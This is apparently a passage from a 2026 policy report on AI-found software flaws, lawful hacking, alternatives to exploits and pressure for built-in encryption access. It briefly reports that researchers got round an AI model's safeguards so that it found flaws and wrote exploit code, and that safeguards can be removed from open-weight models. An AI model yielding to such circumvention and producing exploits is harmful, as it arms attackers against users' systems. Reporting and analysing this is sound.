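This advantage should shrink once software makers clear their backlogs of unpatched flaws. If a company can patch within 48 hours, the ministry may learn of a flaw only when the fix is ready, and the report will help it mainly against people who have not updated their software. China's rule is therefore likely to be most useful during the next few years, while AI finds flaws faster than makers fix them.

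### Who got the strongest models

Access to Mythos depended first on Anthropic and then on the US government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the NSA had access, as did its British counterparts through the UK's AI Security Institute. How the NSA used the model is unclear.

The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* reports that intelligence agencies lacked enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run the latest models from OpenAI and others on their classified networks, but that Mythos could run on older ones. This gave the NSA a practical reason to want Mythos. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) found that technology leaders at civilian agencies had no clear direction on how to obtain or use the model.

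On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries access to Mythos. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, the Financial Times named the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), several European countries, India, Japan and South Korea. None of the countries named was in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East. Most of the new partners received access to protect infrastructure or widely used software, so it did not necessarily help their countries' intelligence agencies.

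Fortune (2026) reported that Apple and Google also had access. They could therefore search their phone platforms for flaws with a model that most commercial spyware customers did not have.

### The US directive of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

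The government issued the order after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. Its later tests included the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which found the flaws and wrote the same demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but if the company is right, the order did not deny foreign hackers the specific ability that prompted it.

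The directive affected American agencies too. Some NSA analysts lost Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). A US official said the NSA's red teams, which attack American networks to test their security, had also lost access. Meanwhile, some early private users, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos, kept the preview version, according to Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026).

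Foreign partners waited longer than American ones to regain access. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later, after Anthropic strengthened Fable's safeguards. Information Age reported that in early July Australian agencies still had not regained Mythos, which they had received only two weeks before the ban. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lost access. By 10 September it was testing Mythos 5 and had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

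The ban lasted less than three weeks, too short to change the balance of hacking ability much, but it showed allies that Washington could cut them off without warning. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US commerce secretary reserved the right to impose controls again, and that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

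The US government cannot recall an open-weight model once a foreign agency has downloaded it. The agency can also remove safeguards that it would face on a company's service. For example, according to Uren, a Risky Business editor used the public version of Claude to find a flaw in a publishing program. Claude would write a harmless proof of the flaw but refused to write an exploit that extracted the administrator's login details. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If some of them publish their models' weights, smaller states will be able to use those models without being invited.

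### A wider gap on phones, a narrower one elsewhere

The gap between states in their ability to hack ordinary networks is probably narrowing. In August 2026 Risky Business reported that suspected Chinese hackers had used publicly available AI tools to breach Thailand's finance ministry and government networks in Taiwan. The tools automated much of the work, from studying the networks to copying data. China already had skilled hackers, so the case does not prove that a beginner could do the same, but a smaller state could obtain the same tools.

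For current phones, the gap is more likely to widen. Suppose a large agency finds 12 usable phone flaws a year and a small one finds two. To build a complete chain, each needs one flaw of each of three equally common kinds. The table shows the chance that each agency has a complete chain at a given moment, assuming it finds flaws at random and loses them only when makers repair them.

| Average life of a flaw | Large agency | Small agency |
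|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | Almost 100% | 97% |
| 1 year | 95% | 12% |
| 3 months | 25% | Less than 1% |

If flaws last a long time, the small agency can slowly collect the ones it needs and have a complete chain nearly as often as the large agency, but if they are short-lived, its first flaw will often be gone before it finds the third. AI could help the small agency find flaws faster, but the agency would need to find six times as many to match the large agency's present rate. These numbers are invented, and there is no public data on how many flaws real agencies find.

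Smaller US allies may be able to share in what the NSA collects. Uren noted that the NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, has emphasised sharing intelligence with allies. But an ally without its own exploit chain would depend on the NSA's willingness to use a scarce exploit against that ally's target.

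## What could agencies use instead of exploits?

In most investigations, company records, seized phones, informants and ordinary surveillance could replace exploits. But unlike a remote hack, none of them reliably gives an agency the current messages of someone who is at large and unaware of being watched. The closest substitutes are an informant in the conversation, a bug in the room or a messaging service that police secretly run. AI reduces the work needed for almost every alternative, mainly because it can read, translate and sort material that agencies could already collect but had no time to examine.

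### Company records and chatbot conversations

The simplest substitute is a warrant for the emails, photographs and phone backups that a cloud provider can read. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, an American company must hand over data it controls even if it stores the data abroad. For a foreign company, investigators usually have to go through its government. The April issue of Schneier's *Crypto-Gram* (2026) relays a 404 Media report that Proton Mail, a Swiss encrypted email service, gave payment information about an account to the Swiss government, which passed it to the FBI. Payment records can identify an anonymous user but don't include the user's messages.

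Chatbots have created a new kind of record. People ask them about debts, illnesses and grudges that they might not mention to a friend, and the company can usually read the conversations on its servers. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known US warrant for a user's ChatGPT prompts, in a child abuse investigation. The suspect had described some of his prompts to an undercover agent. The same month, federal prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. They cited his alleged use of ChatGPT to ask whether a person is at fault if their cigarette starts a fire.

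A suspect's conversations with an AI model can be evidence of intent, which metadata seldom provides. They can also mislead, since someone researching a novel may ask the same question about poison as someone planning a murder. Police cannot get these conversations from any company if the suspect runs an open-weight model on a home computer.

### Assistants that read encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption protects a message only until it reaches the recipient's phone. If an AI assistant on that phone summarises the message or drafts a reply, it needs a readable copy. Matthew Green's *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (2025) explored the consequences in response to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024). *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* (Knodel and Fábrega, 2025) pointed out that Meta had already put its AI into WhatsApp,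 so the consequences were a practical concern.

Green argues that most phones cannot run the best models, so the assistant will often send private data to a remote server. If that is an ordinary server, the company running it can read the data, and police can serve a warrant for whatever the company keeps. A group chat member who turns on such a service also exposes the other members' messages, even if they didn't choose to use it.

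Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to avoid that. It processes requests on machines that run only approved software, keep no data afterwards and are hard for Apple's staff to inspect. Each machine proves to the phone which software it is running, and Apple records every version in a public log. A warrant for last month's requests should therefore produce nothing. Apple could change the software to keep copies, but outsiders might notice the new version. Green considers this much better than an ordinary server but much weaker than encryption, because it depends on complicated hardware and software instead of mathematics.

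Processing on the phone itself leaves no copy with the company, but an assistant that stores information from what it processes may create a second record on the device. The FBI recovered deleted Signal messages from an iPhone's notification database. An assistant's saved summaries could also outlast messages that both people had set to disappear, though police would still need to unlock the phone.

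Green has a deeper worry, which applies to all three designs. Once a phone has an agent that can answer questions about its user's messages, notes and finances, Green writes, the only question left is "who is given access to talk to it". Instead of requesting the data, an agency might ask the agent whether the user has cheated on their taxes. Officials could present this as respectful of privacy, since no officer would read anything unless the answer was yes.

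No US statute specifically covers questioning someone's AI assistant. An order forcing a company to do this would resemble the San Bernardino order, because the company would have to use its own product against a customer. The answers would also be poor evidence, because a model can misread a joke or invent a detail. Investigators would need the underlying messages to prove anything in court. But an agency that wants only a list of people to investigate might accept such errors, and it could question millions of assistants for little more than the cost of running them.

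### Metadata, purchased records and cameras

Agencies can get call records, internet addresses and location history from telephone and internet companies. The argument that agencies enjoy a "golden age of surveillance" is based on this kind of data. US investigators need a court order for much of it, but often with less evidence than a search warrant requires. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that investigators need a warrant to get a week or more of a phone's past locations. Some services have little data to hand over. Signal has answered US subpoenas with only the dates when a user created an account and last connected.

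Police can also collect metadata without a company's help. The August issue of Schneier's *Crypto-Gram* (2026) describes FalcoNet, a device that the Israeli company Cognyte sold to Texas. The device imitates a cell tower, so every phone nearby connects to it. Officers can hide it in a van or a backpack.

Agencies can avoid some court orders by buying data. Brokers sell location records from phone apps, and federal agencies have argued that they need no warrant for something any business can buy. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to require a warrant, but the Senate did not pass it. By August 2026, according to Schneier, Immigration and Customs Enforcement was also buying access to credit card records.

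Of these, AI has changed camera networks the most. To find someone, an officer once had to know a licence plate or watch hours of video. Data reviewed by 404 Media showed that police had used cameras from the company Flock at least hundreds of times to search for people by description, including "person on skateboard". Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation.

Easy searching also spreads mistakes quickly. Police in Los Angeles reported a stolen New Jersey plate, 34 03 DTM, but the report left out the small middle number. Flock's system then flagged a car in Minnesota with the plate 34 10 DTM, and officers arrested the writer who was driving it. Four other cars with similar plates were being tracked around the state that week. Flock replied that its system had reported partial matches, as police had asked, and that officers should check each one.

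The same difficulty affects AI analysis of bulk data. Suppose an agency scans the communications records of 10 million people for 100 who are planning violence. If the system catches 90% of the plotters and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, it produces 90 correct names and about 10,000 wrong ones. Human analysts could not investigate them all. A second AI system could narrow the list, but only by examining about 10,000 innocent people more closely. The approach works better when police start with a known suspect and ask who met him, because they then search a much smaller group.

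This evidence is useful in cases about where someone was, whom they knew or how they spent money. It doesn't reveal what two people said to each other in an encrypted app, so it helps little when a case depends on the words of a threat or an agreement.

### AI on seized phones

Once police can open a phone, the amount of data becomes the problem. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search a phone they seize during an arrest, and the warrant should limit what they look for. A phone may hold 200,000 messages. A detective who spent five seconds on each would need about 278 hours, or seven working weeks.

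Suppose that 50 of the messages matter, and an AI system flags 98% of those and 1% of the rest. The detective then has about 2,050 messages to read, which takes less than three hours. On average, the system misses one message that matters. If that message supports an alibi, the defence has good reason to want its own search of the phone as well as the list from the prosecution's software.

Translation was once an even tighter limit. In 2004 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had more than 120,000 hours of untranslated terrorism-related recordings. AI can now quickly produce a rough translation of such a collection, leaving linguists to check slang, code words and passages that prosecutors want to use.

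These savings could compensate for some lost exploits. If police seize phones from ten members of a gang and can open only three, AI can reconstruct many of the group's conversations from those three, because each phone holds both sides of its owner's conversations. But suspects whose phones are seized learn that police are investigating them, so this method does not work when officers need to watch a plot develop.

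### Getting a password by order or by trick

Agencies could get into a locked phone at almost no cost with a court order for the passcode, if the suspect obeyed. In the UK, police with the required permission can serve a notice demanding it under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. Anyone who refuses can be jailed for up to two years, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency. Schneier noted in his April newsletter that police in Hong Kong can also force people to reveal encryption keys.

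American law is less settled because the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves. The highest court in Massachusetts allowed an order to unlock a phone in 2019, in a case where prosecutors could already prove that the defendant knew the passcode. Indiana's highest court refused to allow one in 2020, reasoning that unlocking the phone would give the state information it did not already have. Federal appeals courts have also differed over the use of fingerprints to unlock phones, partly because officers obtained the fingerprints in different ways.

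A suspect may prefer the penalty for refusing to decrypt a device. A former Philadelphia police officer spent more than four years in jail for refusing to decrypt two hard drives, until an appeals court limited such detention to 18 months. Someone facing decades in prison for child abuse or murder has more reason to keep refusing. Other suspects may destroy the data. Schneier describes the prosecution of an American named Tunick, who gave US border officials a code that wiped his phone. The phone ran GrapheneOS, a version of Android that offers such a code.

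AI helps agencies a good deal in stealing passwords but little in compelling people to reveal them. An agency can send a target a fake login page or a message that appears to come from a colleague, and AI can write it convincingly in the target's language. In February 2025 Google reported that Russian-aligned hackers were tricking people into scanning a QR code that linked their Signal account to the hackers' device. The hackers then received the victims' new messages without exploiting a flaw in Signal or the phone.

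Legally, this is often still hacking. British law treats the covert use of someone's login details as equipment interference, which requires a warrant. The method works best against a busy, unsuspecting target and worst against one who uses a physical security key, since a fake website cannot copy the key and the target has no password to reveal.

### Informants, AI personas and bugs

Encryption does not stop a member of a conversation from sharing its messages with the government. In 2020 an FBI informant joined a Michigan militia group and gave investigators its encrypted chats, in which members discussed kidnapping the state's governor. The defendants argued that the FBI had drawn them into the plot. A jury acquitted two men in April 2022 and could not agree on two others, whom a second jury convicted that August.

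US police generally don't need a warrant to use an informant, because a person who confides in someone takes the risk that the listener will report it. The main legal limit is entrapment, which means persuading someone to commit a crime they were not already inclined to commit. In practice, an informant may need months to win a group's trust and can face violence if discovered. Informants also can't report on a lone attacker who tells nobody about the plan.

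AI personas reduce the labour of undercover work. In April 2025, 404 Media and Wired described Overwatch, a product from the company Massive Blue that runs invented characters on social media and in text messages. Sample characters included a child for traffickers to approach and a "radicalized" protester. A county in Arizona had agreed to pay $360,000, but the technology had not led to any known arrests by summer 2024. One officer might eventually supervise hundreds of such conversations. This would be most useful against online grooming, where offenders approach strangers. A persona would find it much harder to enter a closed group that admits only people its members have met.

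Hundreds of personas would also make entrapment more likely. A human agent has to decide whether someone is worth weeks of work, while software can test the loyalty of everyone in a political forum. If enough personas press enough angry people, a few will probably agree to a crime they would never have started alone.

Agencies have long used physical bugs to get around encryption. In 1999 FBI agents entered the New Jersey office of Nicodemo Scarfo, a suspected mobster, and installed a device that recorded his typing. The recording gave them the passphrase to a file he had encrypted with PGP. A hidden camera can also capture a phone's passcode. Alternatively, agents can wait until the owner unlocks a device and then seize it. In 2013 the FBI arrested Ross Ulbricht, who ran the drug market Silk Road, in a San Francisco library after two agents staged a quarrel behind him and a third took his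 open laptop.

Police usually need a wiretap order to use a covert microphone, and its conditions are stricter than those of an ordinary search warrant. AI can transcribe and translate the recordings, which used to take many hours of listening. Officers still have to find the target and get into the room, so the method fails against someone in a hostile country or a suspect known only by a username.

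### Anom and EncroChat

Anom was an encrypted phone service that the FBI secretly controlled. After US authorities shut down Phantom Secure, which sold secure phones to criminals, a developer working on a replacement offered it to the FBI in 2018. The FBI paid the developer $120,000 plus expenses. The app attached a hidden key to each message and sent a copy to a server where investigators could read it. Criminals recommended the phones to one another. Active users rose from about 3,000 to 9,000 in the months after prosecutors charged the head of a rival service, Sky Global, in March 2021.

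When police ended the operation in June 2021, they had sold more than 12,000 phones in over 100 countries and collected 27 million messages. They arrested more than 800 people and seized over eight tons of cocaine. Police didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the supplier had designed the phones to give them the customers' messages.

The FBI had arranged for a server in another European country to collect the messages and pass them on under a legal assistance treaty. US officials did not name the country, which 404 Media later identified as Lithuania. Defendants complained that they could not check whether its courts had acted lawfully. Germany's Federal Court of Justice nevertheless ruled in January 2025 that prosecutors could use the messages to prove serious crimes. In Australia, defendants argued that police had illegally intercepted their communications. Parliament passed a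 law in 2024 declaring that they had not, and the High Court upheld it in October 2025.

EncroChat, by contrast, was a real criminal phone service that police penetrated. From April to June 2020, French investigators used its own update system to install software on the phones that copied stored messages and then reported new ones. By June 2023, police had analysed some 115 million conversations, and Europol, the EU's police agency, had counted 6,558 arrests worldwide and nearly €900 million in seized or frozen assets. Police did not have to break into each phone separately, but they reportedly still needed an exploit, Bad Binder, so this method is only a partial substitute for hacking.

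Its court disputes concerned secrecy as well as scale. France treated the method as a defence secret, so defendants could not test how police had obtained the evidence. British law bars intercepted messages from most trials, but the Court of Appeal held in 2021 that prosecutors could use these messages. It found that the software had copied them from the phones' storage, not in transmission. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2024 that prosecutors in one member state may request such data from another. It added that a criminal court must exclude evidence likely to have a decisive influence on the findings if the defendant cannot effectively challenge it.

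AI could make another Anom cheaper, since it can write much of the app and search the messages for threats to life. Persuading criminals to trust the product would still be hard, especially now that they know about the first one. The approach also depends on criminals buying special phones, so it cannot reach a murderer who uses WhatsApp. Police could not run a similar service for ordinary people without reading the messages of millions who had done nothing wrong.

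### Breaking the encryption

Agencies could try to break the encryption itself, which would require no one's cooperation and no access to the device. The NSA has always pursued code-breaking, and AI results in 2026 made it look more promising than it had in decades. Those results threaten some parts of deployed encryption much more than others.

A messaging app typically uses two kinds of encryption. Public-key encryption lets two phones agree on a secret key even if others are listening. A symmetric cipher such as AES then scrambles the messages with that key. Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that symmetric ciphers are deliberately messy, which makes them hard to untangle. Public-key systems need a tidy mathematical structure, and people have found only a handful that work, so a new insight could do far more damage to them.

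Two attacks that Anthropic published in July 2026 fit this pattern. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One targeted HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. It roughly halved the scheme's strength in bits and broke a deliberately weakened version in a few hours. The other improved an attack on seven rounds of AES, which uses at least ten in practice. It would require the victim to encrypt 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing, which would take about 1.3 trillion years at a trillion blocks a second.

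The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported to the US government are more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that these weaknesses affect some of the cryptography that protects the internet. On 2 December, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. The companies said their findings did not affect the US post-quantum standards.

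They did not name the weakened systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that they were elliptic curves of about 256 bits, which most secure connections have used to agree on keys. The NSA had told operators to look for those curves, but accepted a larger one, P-384, and the older RSA system as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, then wrote that a reliable source had told him that P-256, one of the smaller curves, was broken, by which he meant weaker than expected but not necessarily open to a practical attack. Valsorda's reading is now the more likely one, but the resources an attack would need, which matter most to an agency, are still secret.

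Bellovin argued in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) that if the NSA still accepts RSA, AI has probably made no progress on factoring large numbers, the problem RSA relies on. He also dismissed the practical importance of a separate Anthropic result on lattices, which underlie some post-quantum systems, because exploiting it would take a quantum computer larger than the universe. Hoffman-Andrews and Portnoy also called that result theoretical in *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (2026).

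If an attack on the smaller curves becomes affordable, intelligence agencies will gain most from traffic they have already recorded. Signal and WhatsApp have long relied on Curve25519, one of the curves that Valsorda thinks is affected. Signal added post-quantum protection to new conversations in 2023, and AppleInsider's *Where and how Apple has already implemented post quantum encryption* (2026) reports that Apple has been adding it to services such as iMessage for years. Messages from before those changes are the most exposed. But Signal changes keys many times during a long conversation, so an agency might have to repeat an expensive attack many times to read all of it.

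Police would gain much less. They seldom have recordings of a suspect's encrypted traffic from years ago, and data on a locked phone is protected mainly by AES and the passcode. The opportunity will also shrink as companies upgrade. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to upgrade their own systems by mid-2027, though neglected systems elsewhere could take a decade or more.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) considers a much larger change, in which AI shows that no public-key system can be secure. Symmetric ciphers would survive, but two strangers could no longer agree on a secret key over the internet. They would have to meet in person or trust an intermediary that could read their messages, and a government could order the intermediary to do so. This would give agencies more access than exploits ever did. It is a possibility to prepare for, not a forecast, because breaking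 one system is much easier than proving that every possible system fails.

### How the substitutes compare with hacking a phone

| Method | Whom it reaches | Encrypted messages? | Case it does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote hack | One target and the target's contacts | Yes, as they arrive | A target whose device the agency has no exploit for |
| Warrant to a company | Account holder and contacts | Only if the company can read a copy | A suspect who stores nothing there |
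| Metadata and purchased data | From one person to millions | No | Proving what people said |
| Camera networks | Everyone who passes | No | Crimes planned and committed online |
| Seized phone | Owner and contacts | Yes, up to the seizure | A plot that police want to watch |
| Stolen login | Account holder and contacts | Sometimes | A target with a physical security key |
| Informant or persona | The people in a conversation | Yes | Someone who confides in nobody |
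| Physical bug | Everyone in the room | Only what people say or type there | A target abroad or unidentified |
| Police-run service | Every customer | Yes | Users of ordinary apps |
| Code-breaking | Anyone whose traffic the agency recorded | Possibly, mostly older ones | Data on a locked phone |

Hacking is among the most intrusive things police can do to one person. But it requires a scarce exploit and, in a criminal case, usually a warrant, so an agency has to choose its targets. Civil liberties advocates fear that agencies without exploits will turn to cameras, data brokers and bulk analysis, which collect data about everyone and often involve no judge. People never had time to search all that data, and AI removes this practical safeguard. A city would not become more private if its police stopped hacking 20 suspects' phones and started searching the movements of a million residents.

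Agencies reply that a licence plate or a call record reveals far less than a conversation, and that officers look at only the few records that match a search. They also say these sources often fail in the cases where they wanted to use a hack. These are good arguments that metadata cannot replace content, but weaker ones about privacy. A year of location records can reveal a person's doctor, church and lover without anyone reading a message, and people in the database cannot tell whether anyone has searched for them.

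Informants, listening devices and warrants for a named person's account are the substitutes that come closest to a hack's narrow targeting. Informants and listening devices are slow, though, and account warrants fail when the company has no readable copy of the data. Legislators could narrow the broader methods by requiring a warrant for each search of a camera network or purchased database, and by requiring the deletion of records that nobody requests within a few weeks. Agencies would lose some of the speed that makes AI searches attractive, but they could still run them on a suspect with a judge's approval.

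## Would a shortage of exploits lead governments to demand built-in access?

A shortage of exploits would add to the pressure for built-in access, and some governments would probably act on it, but governments also demanded such access throughout the years when exploits were plentiful. Ministers in the UK and Australia can already order a company to change how its product works, so a shortage could have the quickest effect there. In the US, Congress or a higher court would have to act first.

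### Green's prediction

Matthew Green forecast that major software would run out of remotely exploitable flaws, and his main concern was how governments would respond. He thinks hacking tools relieved the pressure for built-in access after the San Bernardino case. Once AI removes the flaws those tools depend on, he expects agencies to renew their demands "in earnest" and makers to face enormous pressure to redesign their products.

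Whether legislators would require built-in access depends partly on why they resisted it before. Cryptographers had warned them that criminals and foreign spies would abuse any access built for the police. If that warning persuaded them, it should still persuade them when exploits are scarce. Green fears that it mattered less than experts would like to think, and that the lull was "more of a market that was just pricing supply". On that view, politicians seldom had to choose between secure phones and solving crimes, because the police could usually buy a way into a phone.

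Paolo Stagno of the exploit broker Crowdfense has called the present system the "most democratic". His company profits from that system, but Bellovin and colleagues had already made a similar case for lawful hacking. They argued that its cost forces agencies to choose their targets and that it doesn't require anyone to weaken other people's phones.

Agencies buy exploits in secret, so voters have little say over the trade. A parliament at least debates a law on built-in access in public, even if ministers then use their new powers secretly.

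### Demands made while exploits were plentiful

Demands for built-in access returned in the US within two years of 2016, which suggests that hacking tools had not relieved the pressure for it. Preneel quotes Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, arguing in 2018 that a country able to develop driverless cars could surely design devices that were secure and still open to a court order. Police forces were buying the phone-unlocking tool GrayKey that year. In late summer, the Five Eyes governments jointly warned technology companies that they might legislate if the companies did not help them get access.

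Australia demanded built-in access in December 2018, even though its agencies could buy exploits and work with American and British partners. Its parliament passed the Assistance and Access Act on the last sitting day of the year, after the opposition dropped its amendments because of warnings about terrorism over Christmas.

In a July 2019 speech in New York, William Barr, then US attorney general, called for access to encrypted products. He argued that the added risk to ordinary users would be small compared with the harm from crimes that police could not investigate. He also said that a major incident might turn public opinion his way, and noted that allied countries were already moving towards legislation.

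That December, a Saudi air force trainee killed three people at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. Barr publicly asked Apple to help open the gunman's two iPhones. Apple handed over cloud data but said it could not unlock the phones. In May 2020 the FBI announced that it had got into both without Apple's help and had found evidence of contact with al-Qaeda. Barr still used the announcement to call for legislation, and Wray said the technique was of "pretty limited application", which suggests that access to exploits was not enough to satisfy the agencies. The following month three Republican senators introduced a bill to make large companies decrypt data when served with a warrant, but Congress never passed it.

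The US campaign became quieter after 2020, as Green's account requires, but hacking tools had been on sale for years by then, so their availability cannot easily explain the timing. A new administration took office in January 2021, and large break-ins by foreign hackers then made securing American networks more urgent.

The British record fits the first premise even less well. GCHQ is among the most capable hacking agencies in the world, yet the UK has pressed companies for access harder than almost any other democracy. Green acknowledges that in the UK the debate "metastasized into something worse", so his account of a lull applies mainly to the US.

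Some pressure may also have been private. Reuters reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped a plan to encrypt iCloud backups fully after the FBI complained, but Apple never confirmed this. Green writes in *U.K. asks to backdoor iCloud Backup encryption* (2025) that Apple built the technology in 2016 but did not offer it to users until the end of 2022. If the FBI's complaint was one reason for the delay, the bureau kept access to most iPhone users' backups for six years without a law or a public dispute.

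### Demands that hacking could not meet

These governments were often asking for data that exploits are bad at supplying.

| Demand | Date | What officials wanted | Could hacking supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Assistance and Access Act | December 2018 | Help with particular investigations | Often, if the agency had an exploit |
| Letter to Facebook from US, UK and Australian ministers | October 2019 | Messages, and reports of child abuse among all users | Messages of known suspects only |
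| Barr's request to Apple | January 2020 | The contents of two locked iPhones | Yes, after about four months |
| UK notice to Apple | January 2025 | Encrypted cloud backups | Only by hacking one target at a time |

The letter to Facebook is the clearest case. The company planned to encrypt its messaging services end to end, which would stop it from scanning messages for images of child abuse. According to the letter, Facebook had made 16.8 million of the 18.4 million reports that the US clearing house for such material received in 2018, and encryption could eliminate about 12 million of them. Even an unlimited supply of exploits would not have replaced those reports, because police use an exploit to read the phone of someone they already suspect, not to find suspects among a billion users.

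Hacking also costs too much for routine use. Suppose an agency pays $6 million for an iPhone exploit chain, the middle of the range that Crowdfense offers researchers, and uses it on 30 people before Apple fixes one of the flaws. That is $200,000 per target. If the police could instead serve a warrant on a company that can decrypt a suspect's backup, each extra suspect might take them a few hours of paperwork. Detectives investigating burglary and fraud would therefore want built-in access even if national agencies had all the exploits they could use.

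An intelligence service may refuse to lend police an exploit that a trial could expose, so police can complain of "going dark" even in a country with hackers as capable as GCHQ's.

The first premise is therefore only partly true. Exploits relieved the pressure for built-in access in important cases involving a single suspect's device, and a shortage would bring that pressure back. In the illustration, if Apple repaired the chain after five targets instead of 30, each target would cost $1.2 million. But demands for scanning all messages, or for cheap access to backups, would remain about as strong whether or not exploits were scarce.

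### The court rulings that never came

Exploits also ended the hardest cases before a higher court or Congress had to decide anything, which supports Green's view. San Bernardino and Pensacola each involved a mass killing, a dead gunman and a locked iPhone, about the most favourable facts the government could hope for, but in both cases someone found a way into the phone.

Without an exploit, the government would also have a better argument under the All Writs Act, which prosecutors used against Apple in 2016. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on the Act to uphold an order requiring a telephone company to help the FBI record the numbers dialled on two lines. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy a burden the order imposed, and whether the FBI could have recorded the numbers without the company's help.

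The government's claim that only Apple could open the San Bernardino phone was wrong in 2016, but it would be true of a phone from which AI had removed every usable flaw. Apple could still argue that writing new software to defeat its own security was far more burdensome than connecting a recorder to a telephone line, and that Congress had chosen not to require such work. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn accepted much of that reasoning in February 2016, when he refused to make Apple unlock a drug dealer's iPhone. Prosecutors appealed, then dropped the case after someone gave them the passcode. No federal appeals court has decided the question, so one locked phone in a terrorism case could produce a precedent without a vote in Congress.

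### What companies can be made to do now

| Place | What the law can require | Main limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Build or keep the ability to remove encryption that the company applied | A judicial commissioner must approve each notice | In force under the 2016 Act, with wider powers since 2024 |
| Australia | Use existing abilities to help, or build new ones | No "systemic weakness" | In force since December 2018 |
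| Canada | Build and maintain ways to provide authorised access | No "systemic vulnerability" | Proposed in bills of June 2025 and March 2026 |
| EU | No general duty to decrypt under EU law | Fundamental rights | European Commission roadmap of June 2025 |
| US | Wiretap capability at carriers, plus whatever help a court orders | The reach of the All Writs Act is unsettled | No federal mandate for encrypted phones or apps |

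#### The UK and Apple

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a British minister can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires the company to be ready to help when it receives a warrant. The company may not reveal that the notice exists. Amendments passed in 2024 let the government require companies to give advance warning of product changes that would reduce the government's access. They also bar a company from making such changes while the government reviews the company's objections to a notice.

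In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice concerning Advanced Data Protection, the optional setting that keeps Apple from reading a customer's iCloud backup. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February. That month, Green explained in *Three questions about Apple, encryption, and the U.K.* why Apple could hardly comply in secret. The Act does not clearly limit notices to customers in the UK, as Apple's lawyers had warned Parliament in 2024. If Apple weakened the setting everywhere, one government would control the security of backups around the world. If Apple weakened it only for British users, it would need a separate version of the service, and researchers who compared the versions would probably notice.

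Apple stopped offering the setting to new UK users on 21 February and challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused a Home Office request to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that the UK had agreed to drop its demand. But in October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued another notice in September, this time covering only British users' backups.

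The Home Office got part of what it wanted even without a backdoor, because British customers who could no longer turn on the setting had ordinary backups, which Apple can read and hand over under a warrant. The later notice may have concerned people who had turned on the setting before February, or may have been meant to stop Apple from restoring the setting.

#### Australia and Canada

Australian law lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or, with the approval of two ministers, order it to build a new one. No order may require a company to create a "systemic weakness", which the Act defines as one that affects a whole class of technology. The definition excludes a weakness introduced only into a particular target's device. Lawyers could dispute whether this exception would allow an order like the one in San Bernardino, since Apple could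 adapt software written for one phone to others.

The published reports from the law's early years recorded many requests for voluntary help and no orders for companies to build a new capability. They do not cover ASIO, the domestic intelligence service, whose use of the powers is mostly secret. In 2024 ASIO's director-general, Mike Burgess, said publicly that he might have to start compelling companies that would not cooperate.

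The Canadian government put a similar scheme into Bill C-2 in June 2025. It would have let ministers order electronic service providers, often in secret, to build and maintain ways of giving authorised agencies access. A provider could refuse to introduce a "systemic vulnerability", but critics objected that the cabinet could define key terms by regulation. After strong opposition, the government moved many of the bill's border measures, but not lawful access, into a separate bill that October. In March 2026 it introduced Bill C-22, which kept the proposed power to order providers to build access.

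#### The EU and the US

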